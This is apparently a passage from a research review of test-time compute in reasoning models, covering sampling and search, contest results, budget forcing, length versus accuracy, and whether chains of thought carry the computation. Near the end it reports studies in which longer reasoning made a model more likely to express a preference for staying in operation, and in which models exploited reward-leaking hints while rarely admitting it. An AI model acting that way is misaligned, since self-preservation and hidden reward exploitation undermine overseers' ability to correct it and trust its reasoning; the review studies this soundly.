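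The results also depended on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 tries. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N, because the model seldom wrote a correct solution unaided and the PRM could guide it toward one. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

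They also fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers, using sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Revising did slightly better than sampling the same number of answers independently. Easy questions benefited most from revision alone, and hard ones from a mixture of revisions and new independent answers. The model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so a final step was still needed to select an answer.

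Choosing the best method for each difficulty level, which Snell and colleagues call the compute-optimal strategy, saved up to three quarters of the compute. With search, 16 solutions did about as well as 64 with best-of-N, and with revisions, 64 did better than 256. However, these figures leave out the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest search budget. To achieve the saving in practice, a developer would have needed a way to estimate difficulty with far less compute than this procedure used.

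Later work confirms that the best method varies. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies on eight open models, generating over 30 billion tokens, and found that the best choice depended on the model, the problem difficulty and the compute budget. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that it also depends on the PRM, and that with a well-chosen strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500.

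### Test-time compute against a larger model

Snell and colleagues also asked whether a developer should spend extra compute on pretraining a larger model or on more work per question. A model with n parameters takes about 6 · n · D_pre operations to pretrain on D_pre tokens, and about 2 · n · D_inf to generate D_inf tokens over its lifetime. Making the model M times larger multiplies both costs by M. For the same total, the small model can multiply its compute per question by

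M + 3 · (M − 1) · D_pre / D_inf.

They compared their model with one about 14 times larger, under three assumptions about how heavily people would use it:

| Tokens generated per pretraining token | Extra compute per question for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model usually won on easy and medium questions when usage was light. The larger model won on the hardest questions, and it won more often when usage was heavy. If a model almost never finds the right approach, sampling it 258 times won't help much, but more pretraining may supply what it lacks. Heavy use favors pretraining because a developer does it only once, while every answer requires more test-time compute.

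The comparison favors the small model in two ways. Snell and colleagues used the answer key to sort questions by difficulty, and the larger model gave only one answer per question, without search, although a developer could apply search to it too. The results therefore don't show that search can replace size in general.

### Tree search and DeepSeek's attempt

Beam search discards a partial solution for good once it falls behind. Monte Carlo tree search, the kind used in AlphaZero, can return to it. The program keeps a tree of partial solutions and repeatedly chooses a promising branch, extends it, estimates its value, and updates the estimates for the steps leading there. A common rule picks the next step with the highest

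Q + c · √( ln N / n ),

where Q is the average value found after that step, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has tried step A 15 times with an average value of 0.6, and step B 5 times with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, A gets 1.05 and B gets 1.27, so the search tries B next, although A looks better so far.

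In the original January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek described its own attempt to improve a model through search. It prompted the model to mark separate reasoning steps, searched for answers with the help of a value model, and trained both models on the results. DeepSeek could not reproduce the cycle that works very well in AlphaZero, where better search produces better training data and the improved model then searches better.

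One obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model selects each token from more than 100,000. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each position, but the search then sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also found it hard to train the value model, which guides every step of the search, to score partial solutions accurately. A board game has fixed rules and a definite result, whereas the value of half a proof depends on what the language model can do next.

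DeepSeek concluded that tree search can improve answers at test time if a good value model already exists, but it abandoned using search to improve the model itself. Snell and colleagues describe their lookahead search as a version of Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration. Its poor results suggest that the value model is a weak point at test time too.

### The 2024 informatics olympiad

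OpenAI's best-documented use of large-scale sampling was in programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system that OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for high school students. OpenAI trained the system from o1 with further reinforcement learning on programming problems. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours to solve six problems, with at most 50 submissions for each.

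IOI problems consist of subtasks that earn points separately. For each subtask, o1-ioi sampled 10,000 programs, which OpenAI narrowed down with a hand-designed procedure:

- The model wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and other programs that checked whether the inputs were valid. OpenAI kept 256 inputs per subtask.
- Programs that gave the same output on every input went into one cluster.
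- Each cluster's score depended on a learned scoring function and on how its programs did on the public tests and the generated ones. Every submission from a cluster lowered its score, so that later submissions would try something different.
- The system submitted the best program from the top cluster, taking turns among the subtasks and starting with the hardest. Once it had solved a subtask, it discarded programs for broader subtasks that disagreed with the solution.

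OpenAI later ran an early version of o3 on the same problems. The contest had a maximum of 600 points, and a gold medal took about 360:

| System | How it chose submissions | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most test-time compute | 50 | 395.64 |

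o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When it was allowed 10,000 submissions, the olympiad's grader served as an almost ideal checker, and the score was 206 points higher than with random selection. The system's own elaborate selection procedure gained only 57 points over random selection. The pool therefore contained programs good enough for a gold medal, but the procedure failed to identify them.

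Simple checks accounted for much of the benefit of selection in OpenAI's other test, simulated contests on Codeforces. o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without selection, 2092 after discarding programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full selection procedure. o3 reached 2724, better than 99.8% of competitors.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes o3's success to reinforcement learning and argues that this training made hand-designed strategies unnecessary. o3 had learned to do some of the checking in its chain of thought. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared their outputs on small inputs. OpenAI had built a similar procedure by hand for o1-ioi.

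For o3, OpenAI still drew 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute, a much simpler selection rule than the o1-ioi procedure. OpenAI reports no olympiad score for o3 with random submissions or a single submission, so the contribution of the rule is unknown. The o3 version also had more reinforcement learning and newer training data. The comparison is good evidence that better individual solutions can more than make up for a cruder selector, but it doesn't show that o3 had nothing to gain from a better selector.

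Developers have continued to build procedures around their models. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes training models for these contests with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then using a method called GenCorrect to refine their solutions over several rounds at test time. In tests on the 2025 and 2026 olympiads, one of the systems surpassed the highest human score.

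### o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how the preview version of o3 did with two sample budgets. The costs are estimates at the later price of a related model, o3-pro:

| Samples per puzzle | 100 semi-private puzzles | 400 public puzzles | Cost per semi-private puzzle | Time per semi-private puzzle |
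|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

On the semi-private puzzles, o3 averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample with both budgets, so the runs differed in the number of samples but not in their average length. This is rare in OpenAI's published results. Using about 170 times as much compute cut the error rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. With only six samples, o3 already solved 75.7% of the puzzles, compared with GPT-4o's 5%, so most of the improvement over older models did not come from the larger budget. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

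OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less test-time compute. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, it scored under 3%.

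Later systems have surpassed these results. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 results and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. The competition systems had to run offline on limited hardware, so this progress did not depend on spending thousands of dollars per puzzle.

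### Parallel agents in 2026

Some commercial systems offer parallel sampling as a mode that users can select. Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, both released in the summer of 2025, worked on a question along several lines at once before answering. Parallel sampling can also be faster than extending a single chain, which has to produce its tokens one after another. In the o3 test, using 170 times as much compute took only about ten times as long because many samples could run at the same time.

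Newer systems often sample agents, which can run code and keep files, instead of plain chains of thought. One of the top-ranked ARC-AGI-2 systems, described by Frieder (2026) in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, runs several agents in separate workspaces. Each agent writes and tests a program to transform the grids. A separate refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. The system uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four modest graphics chips, and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

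This design makes selection easier in two ways. The example grids in each puzzle provide a partial check, since a program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. The refiner can also combine or repair attempts, so it could in principle produce a right answer from several wrong ones. A majority vote can only return an answer that appears in some sample, so its accuracy can't exceed coverage. Frieder credits the score to many design, training and inference choices together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the parallel agents.

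The software around a model, often called a harness, can now matter as much as the number of samples. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with a standard harness that lets it carry notes forward. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

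## Longer chains of thought

Sampling and search use extra compute to generate additional solutions. A large reasoning model can also use it within a single chain of thought, by checking a result, going back to an earlier step, or trying another method. This is called sequential test-time compute. Each new token can build on everything before it, whereas independent samples can't build on each other. But Hariri and colleagues point out that with only one chain, the model has to correct an early mistake itself. If one of several chains adds 29 and 17 bags of potatoes and gets 45 instead of 46, the others can outvote it, but a model with a single chain recovers only if it rechecks the sum.

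### Three relations between length and accuracy

The claim that longer reasoning makes models more accurate may be based on any of three observations. One is that responses get longer during reinforcement learning while accuracy rises, as with R1-Zero. Training causes both changes, so this doesn't show how longer responses would affect a finished model's accuracy.

Length also varies between questions. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested models distilled from R1 on four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. Output length grew as a power of problem size, while the chance of success fell roughly exponentially. For example, a chance of exp(−size/30) would be 72% at size 10 and 26% at size 40. Longer answers were therefore right less often, because harder problems caused both the length and the errors. Larger models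 solved larger problems but didn't use fewer tokens.

Finally, an experimenter can make a trained model write longer or shorter chains of thought on the same questions. Only this method tests the effect of length directly, though it may also lead the model to write text unlike its training data.

The same confusion affects discussions of cost. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that spending per task can rise either because models take on larger tasks or because they use more compute on tasks of the same size. Only the second makes a model more expensive relative to a person doing the same work.

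### Budget forcing

Budget forcing, which added 6.7 points to s1's AIME score, can shorten or lengthen the model's reasoning. To shorten it, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking section, so the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker when the model would otherwise stop and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it reread the word and found three.

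Muennighoff and colleagues got a rising curve of accuracy against tokens this way, but most of the curve covers outputs shorter than the model's natural length. Adding "Wait" twice raised the AIME score from 50% to 53.3%, and further additions brought it to 56.7%, or 17 problems out of 30 instead of 15. The gains leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word made little difference. "Hmm" and "Alternatively" left the AIME score at 50%, one problem below "Wait", and matched it on GPQA Diamond.

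Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, took the method apart. Cutting answers short produced a rising curve for every model that could be cut off, including ordinary chat models that had never been trained on long reasoning. As the limit rises, more problems get the number of tokens they need, so the curve says little about whether a model can use extra thinking. Wu also added "Wait" to four other models on the 2024 AIME (figures in percent):

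| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Same answer after the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-32B distilled from R1 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 |

The strongest model almost never changed its answer, but s1 sometimes switched back and forth. For example, it solved one problem after the first "Wait", then got that problem wrong after the second but solved a different one. Without an answer key, users can't tell when to stop the model.

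A newer model shows how much of such a curve can come from unfinished answers. For Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, the starting point was Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, which they tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with different token limits:

| Token limit | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
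| Answers cut off (%) | 100 | 95 | 67 | 33 | 7 |

Up to 32k tokens, accuracy is close to the share of responses that the model finished. It is slightly higher in places, probably because the two rows come from different samples. When the researchers made the model answer at 4k tokens instead of counting unfinished responses as wrong, accuracy rose by only 8.9 points on the AIME, where most of the later tokens were necessary, but by 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond. GPQA questions have four choices, so guessing explains some of that gain, but the model could evidently have answered many of them long before it would have stopped.

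### Effort settings

Budget forcing is a crude control, and asking for a certain length in the prompt works badly unless the model was trained for it. s1 stayed within a stated token limit in only two of five tests. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited the number of steps instead, s1 wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens. A general instruction to think for a short or long time worked better.

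Commercial models now offer a similar choice through an effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, has three sizes with roughly five or six settings each, according to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). The top setting, Ultra, uses about as much effort as the one below it but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner.

Most public detail about how to train such settings comes from open models. Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen3 on a mixture of examples with and without a chain of thought, and a flag in the prompt told the model which to produce. Users can also set a token budget. When the model reaches it, the software inserts a sentence that ends the thinking, much as budget forcing does. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to respond to a keyword for low, medium or high effort in the system prompt.

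Reinforcement learning can teach the same distinction by charging for tokens:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ · (number of tokens).

The developer makes λ larger for training examples marked "low effort". With λ = 0.00002, another 10,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.2, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. With a λ ten times smaller, the threshold is two points. Ring-Zero's developers instead used explicit length limits in their last training stage.

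### Accuracy against tokens in 2026

For models that work as agents, the budgets are now far larger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models with different token budgets on tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics and health. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two software-engineering tests. On the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks, it estimated how long a task can be, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, before a model's success rate drops below 80%:

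| Token budget per task | One recent model | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 40 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 50 million | about 4 hours | about 14 hours |

With twenty times as many tokens, models could handle tasks six or seven times as long. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

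Part of this rise again reflects the relation between length and difficulty. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. A higher token limit therefore lets agents complete longer tasks, even if no task benefits from more thinking than it needs. Agents can also use tokens to call tools and make separate attempts, so these results don't isolate the effect of a longer chain of thought.

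Researchers can measure such a curve by recording the score at several points along one run, or by starting separate runs with different budgets. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that the two methods are comparable only if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. For example, an agent told it has a week may begin differently from one told it has a day.

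### Learning to use length without a checker

s1 learned long reasoning purely by imitation, from traces that nobody had filtered for correctness. Setlur and three other researchers argue in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) that such training makes poor use of a growing token budget. They compare two classes of methods. Verifier-free methods fine-tune a model to copy an expert's traces and use no rewards. Verifier-based methods have the model write its own traces and get a score for each, as in reinforcement learning on final answers.

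The theorem applies to tasks where a trace receives no reward until it contains a correct solution and keeps receiving reward from then on, so finding the solution sooner increases the total reward. For these tasks, with enough data, there are starting models for which some verifier-based method beats every verifier-free one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √H, ignoring logarithmic terms, where H is the token budget. Increasing the budget from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens would quadruple this guaranteed advantage.

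The intuition is that experts solve the same problem in many ways, some short and some long. A model trained to imitate all of them has to use its limited data to learn this variety, most of which has nothing to do with being right. With a reward, the model can instead learn which of its own attempts worked and produce more like them. This requires that the starting model sometimes does much better than its own average, because if all its attempts are equally bad, there is nothing to reinforce.

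The theorem proves only that such starting models exist, so a given language model may not be one. Setlur and colleagues also found, in experiments with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, that verification was crucial for making good use of more test-time compute. But Zavidnyi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can destroy a model's ability to benefit from long chains, while fine-tuning on complete traces preserved it. The length of the training examples matters, as does whether a checker scored them.

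### When longer answers are worse

For the same question, longer answers are often less accurate. Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly sampled from s1 until every answer was shorter than a given limit, which took 655 tries on average for a limit of 3,500 tokens. Accuracy on the AIME fell as they raised the limit. In one problem they inspected, the model took the right approach immediately in the short answer, but backtracked a lot in the longer one and got it wrong.

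Even so, cutting an answer short may not improve it. Suppose half of a model's attempts start well, take 3,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half start badly, take 10,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. The short answers are three times as accurate, but the long ones are long because the model made mistakes early on. Stopping them at 3,000 tokens would probably lower their accuracy below 30%, because the model needs the extra tokens to recover.

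Forcing a model to continue can lower its accuracy, though. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested two versions of budget forcing, one that added "Wait" a set number of times and one that kept adding it until the model had written an exact number of thinking tokens. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, which agrees with Wu's finding that a model pushed past its natural stopping point tends to repeat itself or abandon a right answer. Splitting the same budget among several independent chains and taking a majority vote did up to 20% better than extending one chain.

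In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. They asked models for different amounts of reasoning, and also sorted freely written answers to the same question by length. They counted a result as inverse scaling only if accuracy fell by more than 2%, or the typical error of a numerical prediction rose by more than 0.05, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

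Models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests, so Gema and colleagues built five main tasks. One says that someone has an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits they have, but adds irrelevant probabilities or code. With more reasoning, some models tried to use the extra details and no longer answered "two". Another task asks models to predict students' grades. Longer reasoning made models rely less on study time, the most useful predictor, and more on weaker ones such as sleep. The researchers also tried 15 sets of safety questions, on which longer reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to express a preference for staying in operation.

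Researchers designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the results show ways that long reasoning can fail, but not how often it does in ordinary use. Wasted tokens are probably a more common problem. In *Budget Internalization*, training with a limit of 8,000 tokens cut Qwen3.5-4B's average answer on GPQA Diamond from 11,150 tokens to 4,560, while accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. On LiveCodeBench, the average fell from 38,320 tokens to 8,310, and accuracy fell by one point.

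### The puzzle dispute

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty can be adjusted. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involve jumping checkers, rearranging blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river.

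The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base. They gave both models in each pair the same total compute, so the models without long reasoning could make more attempts. The models without long reasoning did better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds failed completely however much compute they had. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, although they had tokens left. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit in how such models reason.

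Critics answered that the test itself caused some of the failures. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. With 15 disks, this means 32,767 moves, or about 164,000 tokens at five tokens per move, but the limit was 64,000. Alex Lawsen, a researcher who replied within days, instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves, and they wrote correct ones. Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so some of the instances models were marked as failing were impossible.

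*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiments and supported part of each side's case. When given only river puzzles that have solutions, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But on the Tower of Hanoi, models still had difficulty at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to solve the puzzle a few moves at a time. Eight disks take only 255 moves, so the output limit can't be the reason.

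A puzzle like this mostly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without making a mistake. If each move is right 99.9% of the time, a model completes 255 moves without error 77% of the time, 1,023 moves (ten disks) 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves almost never. This is a weakness of a single long chain, but it doesn't imply that the model can't work out how to solve the puzzle. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, avoided this weakness by having small language models produce one move at a time and choosing each move by vote. They solved the 20-disk version, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Agents that can run code can generate the moves with a program instead of listing them by hand.

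### Gains beyond the training budget

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, Tillman (2026) distinguishes between giving a model as many tokens as it was trained to use and giving it more. Some models improve with more compute only up to the most they used on a task in training. Others keep improving beyond that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Most discussions of test-time compute omit this distinction.

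A single unusually long training task shouldn't change the verdict, since a model is unlikely to learn much from it. Tillman therefore measures from a threshold N, chosen so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used N or less. Two numbers then describe how far the gains extend:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves up to 20 times N, its ceiling is 20.
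- The slope compares the gains above N with those that the earlier trend would predict. If f(C) is the performance that the trend predicts at compute C, the slope is the number p for which f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)] matches the actual performance.

*Budget Internalization* describes a model that extrapolates very little beyond its training limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with GRPO and cut every response off at 8,000 tokens. On the AIME, the trained model scored 22.7% with a limit of 4k tokens, 50.4% with 8k, and 56.5% with 16k, 32k or 64k. Counting only this stage of training, its ceiling is about 2 (16k tokens divided by the 8k training limit). The score rose 27.7 points between 4k and 8k but only 6.1 points between 8k and 16k, so the slope at 16k is about 0.22 (6.1 divided by 27.7). The original model was far behind the trained one at 8k but scored 78.8% at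 64k.

The trained model rarely used the extra tokens. With 64k available, its answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, compared with 27,300 for the original model. Stopping early was only part of the problem. When the researchers added "Wait" up to four times to a version trained with a 4k limit, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens, but its AIME score at 64k didn't change. They saw the same reversal in models from Google and Nvidia, and in all 18 of their main training runs.

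The likely cause is that an unfinished response earns no reward, so training discourages whatever the model was doing when the limit cut it off. Training on GSM8K, where answers are short and seldom reach the limit, left the model only 6.8 points below the original at 64k, compared with 22.3 points for the harder problems. It also brought a much smaller gain at 8k. Fine-tuning on truncated traces caused the same plateau without any reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on naturally short traces didn't.

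Tillman thinks there is good evidence that o1 and R1 couldn't extrapolate beyond their training lengths. Some public results for R1's family fit this view. R1-Zero's accuracy and response length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit during training, and the model distilled from R1 gained nothing from "Wait" in Wu's test. Neither result measures R1 itself beyond its training length. The evidence for o1 is even weaker, because OpenAI hasn't published its training lengths and put no numbers on the compute axis of its test-time curve.

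According to Tillman, laboratories began to master extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. AISI's results are consistent with this. Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones, and the latest scored even higher with 100 million tokens or more. On MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier ones couldn't. A group of 16 training attempts of that length would take 16 billion tokens, so developers probably don't train much on tasks of that size.

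Nobody outside the laboratories can confirm this, because the laboratories don't publish how much compute they use per task in training. If a developer trains on much longer tasks than before, its models will improve up to larger budgets without any extrapolation. Agents may also benefit from larger budgets without a longer chain of thought. Tillman expects further gains from managing a model's context better and from having several agents work together. With either method, each stretch of reasoning could stay within the lengths used in training, even if the whole task is far longer.

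## Whether the written steps carry the computation

A longer chain of thought often raises accuracy, but this doesn't show what the text contributes. The words may hold intermediate results that the model needs, or each extra token may just give the model more computation, whatever the token is.

### Why a transformer needs to write things down

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. At each token, a layer can use what the layer below computed for that token and all earlier ones. Results only move up the stack, so a longer prompt allows more parallel computation but not more sequential steps. R1 has 61 layers, so any computation it does before writing its first token must fit into 61 sequential steps.

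A model can get around this limit by writing tokens, because each token comes out of the top layer and goes back in at the bottom. Over a chain of 10,000 tokens, R1 can therefore do up to 61 × 10,000 = 610,000 rounds in sequence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper about overseeing AI systems by reading their reasoning, concludes that any sufficiently long serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the chain of thought.

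Suppose five cups stand in a row, ABCDE, and there are two possible moves. Move 1 puts the first cup at the end of the row, and move 2 swaps the first two cups. The sequence 1, 2, 1 gives BCDEA, then CBDEA, then BDEAC. A model that writes down the row after every move only has to apply one move to the latest row, so the thousandth move is no harder than the third. A model that answers without writing these steps has to combine all the moves inside its layers. It could merge neighboring moves in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 moves. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of moves, while the number of layers is fixed.

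Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made this precise. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long list of moves is outside TC⁰ if two particular complexity classes are different, as most theorists believe. If the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved similar results and found that writing out the steps greatly improved the accuracy of small transformers trained on permutation problems like the cup problem, especially when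 they had few layers.

These theorems are about what some setting of the parameters could compute, not what training will find. They also concern problems of unlimited length, and with the pairing trick, 61 layers would in principle be enough for more moves than any prompt could hold. The argument matters more for problems with no known shortcut, such as working out what a long program does when each line depends on the one before.

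Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models perform on 43 benchmarks without any chain of thought. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. With long reasoning and tools, the best models handle tasks that take people many hours.

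### Replacing the chain with dots

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a chain of thought helps only by giving the model extra computation. They replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots of up to the same length. The dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that extra computation alone does not explain the benefit.

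A model can learn to use dots, however. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. On lists of twelve, it was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 100% of the time when it first produced a series of dots. Twelve items form 220 possible triples, and the model can check each one independently. Dots give it more positions to run these checks in parallel. They don't help with the cups, where each row depends on the one before, because a dot doesn't carry a result from the model's top layer back to the bottom.

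Newer models benefit a little from extra tokens even without special training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in late 2025 that repeating the problem several times in the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from about 45% to 51% when it answered without a chain of thought. So extra parallel computation explains some gains, but probably only a small part of what a real chain of thought adds on hard mathematics.

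### Training on traces that don't fit the problem

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path it found. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every step of the traces the trained models generated.

Training on traces worked much better than training on paths alone. But the models often wrote invalid traces and still found a correct path. Another model, trained on mazes that were each paired with the trace from a different maze, did about as well as the one trained on correct traces, and it did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

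The experiment is strong evidence that a trace can improve a model's answers without describing how the model finds them, but much weaker evidence that the content of traces never matters. The answer to a maze is a list of moves written one at a time, so the model can do some serial computation while writing the path. The irrelevant trace may also serve as filler. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, mismatched steps did lower the pretrained model's score, perhaps because it had already learned what the words in its traces mean, whereas the maze models had no such prior knowledge.

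### Cutting and editing a chain

Another approach is to alter a finished chain rather than the model's training. Lanham and colleagues cut chains off early and made the model answer from what was left. They also inserted a mistake into a chain and had the model continue from there.

The results depended heavily on the task. A chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Larger models also tended to depend less on their chains than smaller ones on the same task. Both patterns would follow from the serial argument, since a more capable model can do more of an easy problem within its layers.

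If cutting the chain short changes the answer, the missing text mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it early, but it may also have used the rest of the chain to check it. Tests that insert a mistake are harder to interpret, because a model will keep its answer if it ignores the chain or if it corrects the mistake, as reasoning models often do. An edited chain is also text that the model would not have written, so the model's response to it may not be typical.

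Reasoning models depend on their chains of thought more for some tasks than for others, as Zavidnyi and colleagues showed by cutting the chains off early on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Training also affects this dependence, and Yu and colleagues found that outcome rewards made the chain less important on some tasks.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out a reason for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought included the hint as a reason for the answer. They corrected for switches that would have happened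 by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1 in 39%. Claude's chains were longer when they left out the hint, averaging about 2,060 tokens compared with 1,440 when they mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models trained in six settings where a hint gave away how to earn reward for a wrong answer learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

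How often a model acknowledges a cue that influenced its answer varies with the test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 acknowledged such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek chat model. Training for long reasoning may therefore make models disclose their reasons more often, though still far from reliably.

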